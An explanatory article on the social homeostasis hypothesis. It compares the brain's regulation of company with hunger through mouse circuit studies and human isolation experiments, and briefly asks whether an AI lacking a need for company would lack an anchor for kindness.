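# Social homeostasis, loneliness and the source of human kindness

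## The question and the ideas it rests on

Social homeostasis is the hypothesis that the brain regulates social contact roughly as it regulates food intake. A shortage of company produces a need that drives the animal to seek company until it has had enough. Neuroscientists have developed the idea mainly through work on mice and rats, but it bears on an old question about people. If people are kind because they need one another, would a mind with no such need be kind? The question is less hypothetical now that AI systems can talk with people all day without anyone having built a need for company into them.

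The worry about AI depends on a chain of three claims:

1. Social contact is an innate need, and the brain regulates it much as it regulates hunger.
2. That need is what anchors human kindness.
3. An AI without the need would therefore lack the anchor.

Any step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Mice may crave company exactly as they crave food, while human kindness has a different source. People's dependence on one another may also keep them decent even if the parallel with hunger is poor. The step to AI needs its own argument, because kindness that came from one source in humans could come from others elsewhere. The view that human niceness is a contingent product of evolution matters for this step.

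### Company, approval and concern

The claim about kindness is easy to misunderstand because the word "social" covers several motives. A woman who visits a sick neighbour every evening may want company because her own house is empty. She may want the street to think well of her, which is an approval drive. Or she may want the neighbour to get better for his sake, whether or not she gains anything, which is concern for others. These motives differ in what would stop each one from prompting a visit. An evening with other friends would satisfy the wish for company. The approval drive would give her no reason to visit if nobody would ever hear of it. Her concern would last until the neighbour was well, and news that a nurse had already cured him would satisfy it completely.

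Kindness, in the strict sense, is helping or sparing others out of concern for them. A shopkeeper who gives honest change to keep his customers benefits them but isn't being kind. This definition limits what it can mean to say that the need for company anchors kindness. Showing that kind acts are really bids for company would not support the claim, because bids for company are not kind acts in this sense. A defender has to argue either that needing company produces concern for others or that it sustains that concern. If the need produced the concern long ago, in evolution or in early childhood, the concern might now persist without it, and another kind of mind might conceivably acquire concern some other way. If the need has to sustain the concern from day to day, kindness ought to weaken in people who have all the company they want.

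One well-known account of the need for company supports the anchor less than one might expect. In *The Need to Belong*, the psychologists Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued that people need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting bonds. They treat approval as a condition for forming and keeping such bonds, so on their account wanting approval goes along with wanting company but isn't the same thing. To satisfy the need, a person has to believe that somebody cares about them, but it is less clear whether they must care in return. Baumeister and Leary think it plausible that mutual concern is desirable but not essential, in which case someone could in principle satisfy the need without being kind to anyone.

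### Hunger as the model

Homeostasis means keeping a quantity near a target level, the set point, by detecting and correcting departures from it. *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis* (Matthews and Tye, 2019) describes such a system as having three parts: a detector that senses the current level, a control centre that compares it with the set point, and effectors that act to close any gap, either inside the body or through behaviour.

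Biologists know more about the cells behind hunger than about those behind other basic needs. Many of these cells sit in the arcuate nucleus, a small region at the base of the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that controls hunger, thirst and sleep. The blood vessels beside it are unusually leaky, so hormones in the blood can reach its neurons. Two groups of these neurons matter most: AgRP neurons, which make agouti-related protein and promote eating, and POMC neurons, which make pro-opiomelanocortin and restrain it. They act as the detector by responding to hormones. *Distinct Firing Activities of the Hypothalamic Arcuate Nucleus Neurons to Appetite Hormones* reports that in mouse recordings ghrelin, a hormone that rises when the body is short of energy, made AgRP neurons fire faster and POMC neurons fire more slowly. Leptin, which comes from fat tissue, had the opposite effect on both.

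Fasting affects the two groups the same way ghrelin does. The review *Neurochemical Basis of Inter-Organ Crosstalk in Health and Obesity* gives evidence that AgRP neurons cause eating. Destroying them dramatically reduces feeding, and activating them greatly increases it. AgRP neurons also send inhibitory signals to POMC neurons, and, as *Neural and Molecular Mechanisms Involved in Controlling the Quality of Feeding Behavior* explains, both groups mostly connect to the same target cells, where their products have opposite effects on a single receptor. *Brain circuits for promoting homeostatic and non-homeostatic appetites* compares this arrangement to a flip-flop, an electronic switch that stays in the last position it was set to. Once ghrelin has activated the AgRP neurons, they stay active after the ghrelin is gone, until activity in POMC neurons quiets them.

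Describing AgRP and POMC neurons as evenly matched opponents is probably too simple. *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* cites an experiment by De Solis and colleagues in which eating required AgRP neurons to become more active and POMC neurons to become less active at the same time. The detector and the control centre are also not separate pieces of tissue, since the arcuate neurons seem to do some of both jobs. The three parts are best understood as functions that some set of cells has to perform.

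### The drive as a formula

The simplest way to write a homeostatic drive is as a squared distance. Let *h* be the current level of whatever the system regulates and *s* the set point. Then

drive = (*s* − *h*)²

reward = drive before the act − drive after it

Suppose the set point is 10, the animal starts at 4, and each portion of food adds 2. The first three portions reduce the drive from 36 to 16, then to 4, then to 0, so their rewards are 20, 12 and 4. A fourth portion takes the animal past the set point and has a reward of −4. The same portion is therefore worth less as the animal fills up, and past the set point it becomes a punishment.

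This is a simplified form of homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* for variables such as glucose and body temperature. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. It usually takes the reward as given, and Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain where it comes from. They raise the gap on each bodily variable to a power *n*, add up the results and take the *m*-th root of the sum. With a single variable and *n* equal to twice *m*, this gives the squared distance.

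The longer formula is useful when needs compete. For suitable values of *n* and *m*, a growing deficit in one variable lowers the reward for fixing another, so a very hungry animal gets less reward from anything other than food. Matthews and Tye cite a consistent result, in which either hunger or artificial stimulation of the AgRP neurons made mice living alone eat even when they could meet a new mouse.

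Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, the behaviour that maximises its total reward also minimises its total discounted distance from the set point. Without discounting, the animal would regain on its return whatever reward it lost by drifting away from the set point, so even a long and dangerous excursion would not reduce its total reward.

The theory also says that an animal estimates what a mouthful will do for it from taste and feel, before digesting it, and this will matter for company. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain an old experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same water straight into the stomach. Yet when experimenters divided the water between the two routes, the point at which the animals stopped depended only on the total. Something can therefore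 reward an animal without meeting its need, as saccharin does by tasting sweet but having no calories.

### From hunger to company

The social homeostasis hypothesis holds that animals regulate social contact much as they regulate food intake. It builds on the work of Baumeister and Leary, who in 1995 proposed tests for whether belonging is a basic motive. Among these were satiation and substitution. People with many close ties should look for new ones less eagerly than people with few, and a new friend should in the long run be able to replace a lost one. They suggested that the need to belong could be almost as compelling as the need for food. The psychologist John Cacioppo later added the idea that loneliness is a warning signal. *Loneliness Across Phylogeny and a Call for Comparative Studies and Animal Models* (Cacioppo, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2015) compares loneliness with hunger and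 physical pain, each an unpleasant signal that moves an animal to deal with a threat to its survival, and argues that something like it exists in many social species besides humans.

Matthews and Tye expanded the idea of an alarm into a model of a control system. Biologists had already used the term "social homeostasis" for the way an ant or bee colony keeps its organisation stable, and the two neuroscientists applied it to individual animals. According to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, the proposal followed work by Tye in 2016 on brainstem neurons that become active when a male mouse meets another after a day alone. In their proposal, a detector registers the amount and quality of an animal's social contact, a control centre compares this with what the animal expects, and effectors raise vigilance and prompt the animal to look for others. Matthews and Tye wrote that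 they could only speculate about which neurons played which part.

It is also unclear what *h* would stand for, because social contact has no obvious unit comparable to glucose concentration. Matthews and Tye think the detector would have to recognise individuals and judge their rank before it could register a shortfall. They also let the set point vary with age, sex, species, past experience and circumstances. A later review with almost the same title, *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis: Dynamic Range Plasticity*, adds a tolerated range of contact, which experience can shape, so that the set point need not move whenever circumstances change. These additions are reasonable, but each makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Confidence in it has grown nevertheless. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), a review from Catherine Dulac, who runs a neuroscience laboratory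 at Harvard, describes increasing evidence in animals and humans that social interaction is a need under homeostatic control.

Most of the animal evidence concerns social isolation, the objective absence of contact. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or poorer company, than one wants, and people can feel it in a marriage or a crowd. Cacioppo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two species of monkey. An hour away from a mate raised the stress hormone cortisol in titi monkeys, which pair off for life or nearly so, but not in squirrel monkeys, which don't form such pairs. When experimenters separated mothers from infants, the squirrel monkeys showed the stress response and the titi monkeys did not. The animals' reactions depended on whom they had lost. Researchers can isolate a mouse by taking away all its companions, but they have to infer that it is lonely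 from what it does next.

A drive is innate if genes build its basic trigger, even if the animal learns what satisfies it. A baby gets hungry without being taught, but has to learn what it can eat. Baumeister and Leary call the need to belong "innately prepared" and expect to find it in every culture, at different strengths in different people. The rival view is that people learn to want company because it brings other good things. Freud, for example, derived the wish for company largely from the sex drive. Baumeister and Leary admit that it is hard to show that one motive does not derive from another.

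Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, housed adult female mice from six laboratory strains alone for up to five days and then returned them to their siblings. All six strains showed social rebound, meaning extra interaction on reunion, but it was weak in some strains and very strong in one. This suggests that genes influence how strongly mice feel the lack of company. It doesn't rule out learning, since these mice had shared cages with their siblings before the test.

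### Seeing and switching neurons

Much of the evidence comes from three laboratory techniques. In calcium imaging, researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires, and record the glow through a small lens. In optogenetics, they give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and turn those neurons on or off with light. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that come a few seconds after a patch of brain has been active. It needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers.

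Only optogenetics shows directly that particular neurons cause a behaviour, as it did for the brainstem neurons on which Matthews and Tye based their proposal. These cells release dopamine, a chemical many people associate with pleasure. When experimenters silenced them with light, mice that had spent a day alone lost some of their preference for company, while mice from shared cages behaved as before. Stimulating the cells made mice more sociable. But with no other mouse around, they avoided the stimulation, which suggests that it felt bad and that they sought company partly for relief.

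Hunger also works through relief from something unpleasant. Ding Liu, who led the 2025 mouse study, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Food, water — and a friendly face*, that anyone looking for "hunger neurons" should look for cells that are active while an animal goes without food, not while it eats. His team applied the same reasoning to the need for company. They recorded from the hypothalamus while mice were alone and after they were reunited, and found separate groups of isolation neurons and reunion neurons.

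## The case that company is a need like hunger: the mouse circuits

Catherine Dulac and Ding Liu believe that these two groups of cells do for company what the arcuate neurons do for food. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac describes a "counter" in the brain that tracks how much food, water or sleep an animal has to make up, and her team thinks it has found one for company. She told the Harvard Gazette that the circuits' similarity shows how fundamental the social need is. Liu told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that some cultures treat loneliness as shameful or unnecessary, but he sees it as a physiological response, "an alarm signal".

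A mouse might seek company after days alone without having any such counter, because it is anxious or keen to investigate anything new. To show that company is a need like hunger, researchers therefore need to find hunger-like behaviour that such mundane explanations don't fit. They also need to find cells whose activity follows the need and causes the behaviour, and a sense by which a mouse registers that it has company. Liu's team has evidence on each point.

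### Rebound and satiety

Liu and colleagues first measured how much two cagemates normally interacted during ten minutes in a fresh cage. One then lived alone for five days while the other stayed with the group. On the first, third and fifth days, the two met again for ten minutes, and the researchers timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under her cagemate. They used only females because males tend to fight or mate after isolation, which would have confounded the measurement.

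In all six strains, the rebound grew with the time spent alone. The team used FVB mice, which had the strongest rebound, for most of the later experiments, and the more moderate C57 strain as a check. In FVB mice, the rebound began growing within the first twelve hours and stopped growing after the fifth day. An hour with a cagemate satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

This fits the formula for a homeostatic drive fairly well if *h* is a running tally of recent contact that fades while the mouse is alone. The tally can't fall below zero, so the drive can't rise above *s*² and the rebound should level off, which it did. Each minute of a reunion should reduce the drive less than the minute before, and the mice did interact less as the reunion went on. But the tally would have to fill much faster than it fades, since one hour of company made up for 120 hours without it. Nobody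 has measured such a tally directly.

Other explanations of the rebound found little support. Eight FVB mice showed no more interest in an object, such as a plastic tube, after isolation than before it. Isolated mice were no more anxious than group-housed ones in two standard tests, with five and nine mice, and the strains that earlier studies had found sensitive to stress did not rebound more strongly. When six mice could choose between a chamber with one cagemate and a chamber with three, they preferred the three after isolation but not before it. They were also less drawn to strangers after isolation. Liu and colleagues conclude that isolation makes a mouse want its own group back, rather than novelty in general.

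### Cells that follow the need

The team looked for the counter in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that earlier work had tied to social behaviour. They implanted lenses in six FVB mice and six C57 mice and used calcium imaging to record neurons while each mouse was alone, during a cagemate's five- or ten-minute visit, and after the cagemate left.

The researchers sorted the neurons by comparing each cell's activity during the visit with its activity beforehand. Each cell's score was the probability that it was more active at a randomly chosen moment of the visit than at a randomly chosen moment alone, so a neuron whose activity didn't change with company scored about 0.5. Reunion neurons scored above 0.7 and isolation neurons below 0.3, and both had to have scores more extreme than shuffled recordings would usually produce.

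By this definition, isolation neurons must quieten when a cagemate arrives, so their quietening proves little. But they also became active again when the cagemate left, and were more active in mice with stronger rebounds, which is more telling. The link between activity and rebound held in both strains, and reunion neurons showed no such link. After three days alone, the two strains had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in FVB mice, which also rebound more.

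Over shorter periods, too, the cells behaved roughly as a counter would have to. The team followed four mice through their first six hours alone. The isolation neurons stayed active throughout, their number rose in the first few hours, and a small share of them became steadily more active. After a brief visit, the combined activity of the two groups took minutes to return to its earlier level, which suggests that the visit relieved the need only temporarily.

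A neuron that responds to a returning cagemate might respond to anything pleasant or exciting. To test this, the team took mice that had spent three days alone and gave them ten minutes with food (after a night of restricted feeding), an unfamiliar female, a pup, or a castrated male, which could provide company without mating or fighting. They also held mice up by the tail, which is stressful. In four FVB mice, both groups of neurons responded quite differently to the cagemate than to any of these. The team also checked brain tissue for molecular traces of recent activity and found that neither physical restraint nor hunger had activated either group.

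The pup is a useful control because other preoptic neurons govern parental care. The results with the unfamiliar female and the castrated male are harder to interpret, since both provide some company. Perhaps the circuit responds to the return of the mouse's own group, which would fit with the isolated mice being less interested in strangers.

Genetic markers also distinguish the two groups, independently of the recordings. Isolation neurons are excitatory, which means they make their target cells more likely to fire, and they are rich in the product of a gene called *Mc4r*. In three mice, the team recorded only from preoptic neurons that use this gene. Of the cells that responded to company, 67% behaved as isolation neurons, about three times the share in recordings that didn't select cells by gene. Around 80% of reunion neurons are inhibitory, and their characteristic gene is *Trhr*.

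To see how the groups connect, the researchers used a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards across a single synapse, from a neuron to the cells that send signals to it. In four mice the virus passed from isolation neurons into reunion neurons. Since most reunion neurons are inhibitory, this suggests that a cagemate's arrival activates the reunion neurons, which then silence the isolation neurons. When the cagemate leaves, the reunion neurons would fall silent and the isolation neurons could fire again.

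### Switching the cells on and off

The team used optogenetics to test whether these neurons make a mouse sociable. During isolation or a reunion, they gave mice a drug that caused the neurons active around that time to start making a light-sensitive protein. Weeks later, they could switch those neurons on or off with light.

Switching on the isolation neurons with light made ten group-housed mice interact more, although they already had company. It also strengthened the preference of eight mice for a chamber with another mouse in it. The team also stimulated the neurons for 5, 10 or 20 minutes while a mouse was alone, then turned the light off and brought in a companion. The mouse showed a rebound, which was larger after longer stimulation. The effect therefore outlasts the stimulation, somewhat as AgRP neurons stay active after ghrelin has gone.

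Switching off the isolation neurons reduced the rebound of isolated mice, whether the team did it just before the reunion (eight mice) or during it. It also weakened their preference for company in a test with seven mice. The team got similar results in both strains when they selected the neurons by the *Mc4r* gene instead of by their past activity.

Stimulating the reunion neurons shrank the rebound in six isolated mice and had no effect on seven that already had company. A satiety signal should behave like this, because a mouse that already has company has no social appetite to suppress. But switching these neurons off during a reunion did not enlarge the rebound in eight mice. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have reached too few of the cells, or that the brain has other ways of producing social satiety. Either could be true, but for now the evidence that isolation neurons are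 necessary for social need is stronger than the evidence that reunion neurons are necessary for satiety.

The team also let mice walk freely between two chambers, with the light on in only one. Eight mice avoided the chamber where the light activated their isolation neurons, while seven preferred the chamber where it activated their reunion neurons. Apparently, being alone feels bad to a mouse and having company again feels good, and light can produce either feeling without any change in the mouse's company.

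### Where the signals go

Isolation changes more than a mouse's interest in other mice. To find out how one group of cells could have such varied effects, the team traced the isolation neurons' fibres to their targets and tested several of these connections separately.

Some fibres run to the lateral habenula, a small region that processes unpleasant experiences. When the researchers stimulated only these fibres in six mice, the mice avoided the place where they had been stimulated, but they ate and socialised as usual. Other fibres run to the arcuate nucleus. Isolation activated the POMC neurons there. These neurons restrain eating, and mice living alone lost weight. Stimulating this pathway made hungry mice eat less, but they didn't avoid the place or behave differently towards other mice. Hunger can also outweigh the wish for company, so the two needs compete in both directions.

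A third pathway reaches cells in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, that release oxytocin, a hormone important in social bonding. The team used chemogenetics, which works like optogenetics but uses a drug instead of light to switch cells on or off. Activating the oxytocin cells during isolation made the later rebound larger, and inhibiting them made it smaller, with seven mice in each comparison. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors also reduced the rebound in a test with eight mice. Oxytocin seems to help build up the wish for company while the mouse is still alone.

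The reunion neurons send signals to areas including the ventral tegmental area, whose dopamine cells take part in reward. Many of those cells send signals to the nucleus accumbens, where the team saw dopamine rise in three mice at a reunion. When the team raised dopamine there in six mice with a drug that slows its removal, the mice interacted more. The reunion neurons may thus make company rewarding while it lasts and also gradually shut down the need for it, two effects that oppose each other at first. Similarly, the first mouthfuls of a meal are the most enjoyable and also begin to satisfy hunger.

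### How a mouse knows it has company

No hormone in the blood signals that a companion is nearby the way ghrelin signals a shortage of energy, so any brain system that tracks company has to rely on the senses. Liu and colleagues tested the senses one at a time.

Sight did not matter much. FVB mice inherit a retinal disease that blinds them, and a version of the strain with normal vision rebounded just as strongly. To test hearing and smell, the team split a home cage with a slotted plastic divider. For three days, one mouse could hear and smell two cagemates on the other side but not reach them. The seven mice housed this way later rebounded about as much as mice that had lived entirely alone. Mice with a mutation that impairs pheromone detection also rebounded normally and became satisfied at the normal rate.

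To test touch, the remaining candidate, the researchers injected seven mice before a reunion with a drug that dulls touch sensors in the body without reaching the brain. These mice kept up their rebound for longer, as if the contact were satisfying them more slowly. In other mice, the team used genetic methods to destroy some of the sensory neurons that respond to touch. These mice had a smaller rebound than normal after three days alone. The results may differ because of when touch was reduced. The drug dulled it only while the mice were trying to satisfy their need. The other mice had lacked the neurons all along, so being alone may have made less difference to what they felt. Liu and colleagues think these mice still rebounded somewhat because some touch neurons survived the procedure.

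The cloth tunnel experiment removes the companion altogether. It was inspired by the psychologist Harry Harlow's finding that infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a soft cloth dummy rather than a wire one. Liu and colleagues offered mice two plastic tunnels, one bare and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, FVB mice went through the cloth tunnel more often than the bare one, but they showed no preference when living in a group. C57 mice did not develop the preference even after longer isolation, so touch may matter less to them.

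The team then tested whether soft touch could reduce the need for company. They measured a mouse's rebound after a day alone, sent it through a tunnel thirty times over about ten minutes, and measured the rebound again. A furry lining lowered the second rebound, but a bare tunnel made no difference. Leaving a cloth tunnel in the cage during the day of isolation also lowered the later rebound.

Imaging showed a matching change in the brain. While isolated mice ran through a furry tunnel, more than 90% of the isolation neurons became less active and about 35% of the reunion neurons became more active. The samples were small, with 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons, so at most one isolation neuron did not become less active. Soft touch quietened nearly all the cells for social need but activated only a minority of those for social satiety, which suggests that a real companion supplies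 something that fur does not.

Dulac thinks the result shows that soft touch partly fulfils the need for company. Steve Chang, a Yale neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that sensory cues can almost "override the system". Both could be right if the brain estimates company from touch in the way Keramati and Gutkin think it estimates a meal from taste, since a substitute can make a quick estimate wrong. Critics of the comparison with hunger ask whether the mouse is still missing anything after the tunnel has calmed it.

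### The dopamine cells of the brainstem

Before the preoptic cells were discovered, Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye had studied the same need in the brainstem, in the dopamine neurons of the dorsal raphe nucleus. They later based their model on these neurons. For *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (2016), Matthews, Nieh and colleagues kept male mice alone for 24 hours and then examined slices of their brains. They compared the currents through two types of receptor to measure the strength of the synapses that excite these neurons, and found that the synapses were stronger in isolated mice. Moving mice to a new cage with their group did not have this effect, so the cause was being alone and not the disruption of the move. Isolation did not strengthen the same kind of synapse in the ventral tegmental area, whose dopamine neurons are the better-known candidates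 for social reward.

The team then recorded from the dorsal raphe neurons in nine living mice. The neurons responded more strongly to first contact with a young mouse when the recorded mouse had spent a day alone than when it came from a shared cage. They also responded more strongly to the young mouse than to a new object. Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) note in *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* that a scanning study found heightened midbrain responses to social stimuli in people after ten hours alone.

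The 2016 study used optogenetics to establish the cells' role in sociability, stimulating them in 11 mice and silencing them in another 11. Surprisingly, stimulation increased sociability more in dominant mice than in subordinate ones, and silencing the cells after isolation also reduced it more in dominant mice. Rank accounted for about half the variation in the first effect and over 60% in the second, though figures from 11 animals are rough. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a dominant mouse has better company to lose, while a subordinate may be in a state like loneliness even among its cagemates. They take the link with rank as a sign that the neurons represent the mouse's own experience of being alone, and not just the disappearance of familiar sights and smells. This evidence is indirect, because a mouse can't describe loneliness, but observers can at least measure its rank.

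Lee and colleagues wanted to know how the same cells could make mice more sociable and also, when they were alone, eager to get away. They implanted optic fibres over three of the regions the neurons send signals to and stimulated the nerve endings in each one separately, again in male mice.

Stimulation in the central amygdala increased the preference for company in a group of 29 mice, and one of the study's peer reviewers judged this the largest effect of the three. The mice did not avoid the place where they were stimulated. Stimulation in the rear part of the basolateral amygdala made 14 mice avoid the place but did not make them more sociable. In the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region involved in responding to vague or lasting threats, stimulation made 24 mice rear up on their hind legs more often while another mouse was in the cage. Lee and colleagues interpreted the rearing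 as exploration, part of the watchfulness that also accompanies loneliness in people.

They then silenced the same endings after a day of isolation. Silencing them in the central amygdala blocked the rebound (20 mice, 12 controls). Silencing them in either of the other regions didn't, but those groups had only six and seven mice, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The link with rank also reappeared in the central amygdala, where rank explained about 30% of the variation in how much stimulation raised sociability. That is less than in 2016, but the group was larger.

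The pathways are less separate in their wiring than in their effects on behaviour. Using coloured tracers, Lee and colleagues found that about half of the dopamine neurons that reach the central amygdala also branch to the bed nucleus, while about a tenth also reach the rear basolateral amygdala. One neuron can therefore contribute to both sociability and watchfulness, and its effect depends partly on how the receiving cells respond.

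Both laboratories found that the unpleasantness of isolation and the pursuit of company can occur separately. The habenula pathway in Dulac's mice produced avoidance without changing sociability, while Tye's group found that the central amygdala pathway produced sociability with no sign of avoidance. This complicates the idea that a lonely animal seeks company purely to escape a bad feeling. Relief may be part of the motive, but the brain can apparently drive an animal to seek company without it. Matthews and colleagues point out that eating is similarly divided, with separate circuits for the pleasure of food and for ending the discomfort of hunger.

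The preoptic and brainstem cells may belong to one system, because reunion neurons send fibres to the dorsal raphe. No experiment has yet tested what that connection does, and the preoptic work used female mice while the brainstem work used males.

### The two circuits side by side

Dulac's team is impressed by the resemblance between the hypothalamic cells that control the need for company and those that control hunger. Both needs involve an opposed pair, in which one drives the animal to end a shortage and the other restrains that drive. Yuki Oka, who studies thirst at the California Institute of Technology and was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that thirst follows the same push-pull pattern.

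The hunger and social circuits differ in their details, including the direction of inhibition. AgRP neurons, the hunger cells, inhibit the satiety cells, whereas in the social circuit the satiety cells inhibit the need cells. This probably doesn't weaken the comparison much, since the established needs don't share a single design either. Augustine, Lee and Oka conclude in *Neural Control and Modulation of Thirst, Sodium Appetite, and Hunger* that the appetites for water, salt and food each have their own mechanisms for starting and stopping.

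| Part | Hunger | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What the system regulates | The body's energy supply | Social contact, for which there is no agreed unit |
| How the brain detects the level | Mainly hormones such as ghrelin and leptin, with taste as an early estimate | Mainly touch, at least in FVB mice |
| Cells active during deprivation | AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus | Isolation neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus |
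| Cells that restrain the drive | POMC neurons in the arcuate nucleus | Reunion neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus |
| Direct inhibition between the groups | AgRP neurons inhibit POMC neurons | Reunion neurons inhibit isolation neurons |
| Switching on the deprivation cells | Mice eat far more | Mice that already have company seek more |
| Removing or silencing the deprivation cells | Destroying them greatly reduces eating | Silencing them reduces the rebound |
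| Longer deprivation | A stronger drive to eat | A larger rebound, up to about five days |
| A substitute that acts through the senses | Saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories | A soft tunnel with no companion in it |
| Effect on the other need | Hungry mice may eat when they could meet another mouse | Isolated mice lose weight, and one isolation pathway suppresses eating |

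## What a day alone does to people

People, unlike mice, can say whether they feel lonely. *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) followed up the mouse work on dopamine neurons by testing the same 40 adults after ten hours without company and after ten hours without food.

### Ten hours in a room

The participants were aged 18 to 40 and mostly students, and 27 were women. The team excluded anyone who lived alone, felt very lonely or had few social ties, so a day alone was a sharp change for every participant.

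On the isolation day, participants handed over their phones and laptops and stayed in a room from nine in the morning until seven in the evening. They had an armchair, a desk and a fridge full of food. They could do puzzles, draw or play games such as Tetris, but the team ruled out email, social media and fiction as social stimulation. On the fasting day, participants stayed at home and had only water. A third, ordinary day had no restrictions on food or company, although the team asked participants not to arrive hungry. The order of the days varied from person to person, and each day ended with a brain scan.

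During each deprivation, participants rated their feelings every two hours on a scale from 0 to 100. By the end of the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than at the start. On average, craving for company rose (*t* = 5.00), as did loneliness (5.17), discomfort (5.57) and dislike of the isolation (4.13), while happiness fell (−4.21). The *t* value is the average change divided by its standard error. The probability of seeing so large a change by chance (*P*) was below 0.001 for every measure.

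Fasting also made people uncomfortable and less happy, but it had a much stronger effect on craving (*t* = 17.40). After ten hours, the average craving was 80 for food and 66 for company, and craving for company varied more from person to person. Measured against the variation between participants, craving for company had risen by about 0.8 standard deviations and craving for food by about 2.9. Ten hours without company may be a milder deprivation than ten hours without food.

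### What the scans showed

In the scanner, participants saw pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers. The team was mainly interested in the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, two neighbouring parts of the midbrain that are rich in dopamine neurons. These areas are small and hard to scan, so the team located them in two ways. They used an anatomical atlas, and they also identified the spots in each person's midbrain that responded most to new pictures and the chance of winning money.

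With both methods, the midbrain responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation. Only the spots that responded to money and novelty also responded more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting (*P* = 0.01). The area defined by anatomy responded to social pictures almost the same after either one (*P* = 0.50).

Comparison with the ordinary day complicates the result further. Isolation lowered the midbrain's response to food pictures but did not detectably raise its response to social ones. Fasting showed a weaker tendency to lower the response to social pictures. Tomova's team suggests that people normally want many things, and a shortage of one makes the others matter less. Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows for this. But the team did not control how much company people had on the ordinary day, so some may have arrived already wanting more company.

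After isolation, people who had reported more craving for company on a questionnaire just before the scan also had a stronger midbrain response to social pictures. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the response was unrelated to the craving they reported in the scanner, straight after seeing the pictures (0.05). The pattern was reversed for food, with a correlation of 0.31 for craving reported in the scanner and 0.05 for the questionnaire. These differences could be chance, but they make the link between craving and the midbrain response look less secure than either of the larger correlations would suggest alone. Similar correlations appeared on days when participants had not gone without food or company, so the midbrain response seems to reflect how much a person wants something, whether or not they have just been deprived of it.

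The team also trained a program to distinguish food pictures from flowers by the pattern of midbrain activity in hungry participants. After isolation, the same program distinguished social pictures from flowers with 54.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but it did almost as well on the ordinary day (53.4%). A more direct comparison better supported a shared craving signal. The pattern for social pictures after isolation was closer to the pattern for food after fasting than to the pattern for food on the ordinary day (*P* = 0.025).

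Outside the midbrain, the two deprivations had different effects. The table covers the striatum, which receives many of the midbrain's dopamine signals, and four other regions that earlier studies had linked to craving.

| Region | Food pictures: stronger response after fasting than after isolation? | Social pictures: stronger response after isolation than after fasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens (striatum) | Yes (*P* < 0.001) | Not clearly (*P* = 0.04) |
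| Putamen (striatum) | Yes (*P* = 0.002) | No (*P* = 0.17) |
| Caudate (striatum) | Not clearly (*P* = 0.06) | Yes (*P* = 0.003) |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Yes (*P* = 0.005) | No (*P* = 0.79) |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | No (*P* = 0.34) | Yes (*P* = 0.01) |
| Insula and amygdala | Not clearly (*P* = 0.05 and 0.06) | No (*P* = 0.32 and 0.33) |

The split is probably less clean than it looks in the table. The nucleus accumbens also responded somewhat more to social pictures after isolation, but the difference didn't meet the stricter threshold the team used because it was testing several regions. Still, the team searched the whole brain and found no area where both effects were statistically significant.

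### Why the overlap does not prove a regulator

The midbrain result is reasonable evidence that people who have been alone want company in something like the way hungry people want food. It is much weaker evidence that the brain has a system dedicated to regulating company. The same part of the midbrain responds when people crave drugs, and the team used offers of money to locate the spots that gave its clearest result. A response to money isn't taken as evidence that the brain keeps money near a set point. A general signal for wanting would produce the overlap between food and company even if people had merely learned that their friends are fun.

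The scans were also too coarse to show whether the same cells respond to food and to company. Each point in the image covered a three-millimetre cube of brain containing a great many neurons. The scans took place before participants had company again, so they could not show social satiety.

Another problem is that on the isolation day participants gave up company and also their phones and the internet, which they could keep while fasting at home. The stronger response to social pictures suggests that company was at least part of what they missed, but a better comparison would take away only company.

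### Tiredness in the laboratory and in lockdown

*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) came close to that comparison. Thirty women in Vienna each spent three eight-hour days in a laboratory room without their own phones or the internet. On one day, they had four meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family. The team removed the calls on another day and the meals on the remaining day.

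Without the calls, loneliness was 13 points higher on a 100-point scale and the desire for contact was 14 points higher. Without the meals, hunger was 33 points higher and the desire for food was 35 points higher. Each deprivation increased only the matching desire, which supports the 2020 finding that people crave the particular thing they lack.

The women also felt less energetic without calls, by 1.7 points on a scale from 4 to 20. This was comparable to the 1.3-point drop without food, even though going without conversation doesn't deprive the body of calories. Boredom explained only part of the effect. Stress, anxiety, heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol did not rise, perhaps because the women knew when the day would end.

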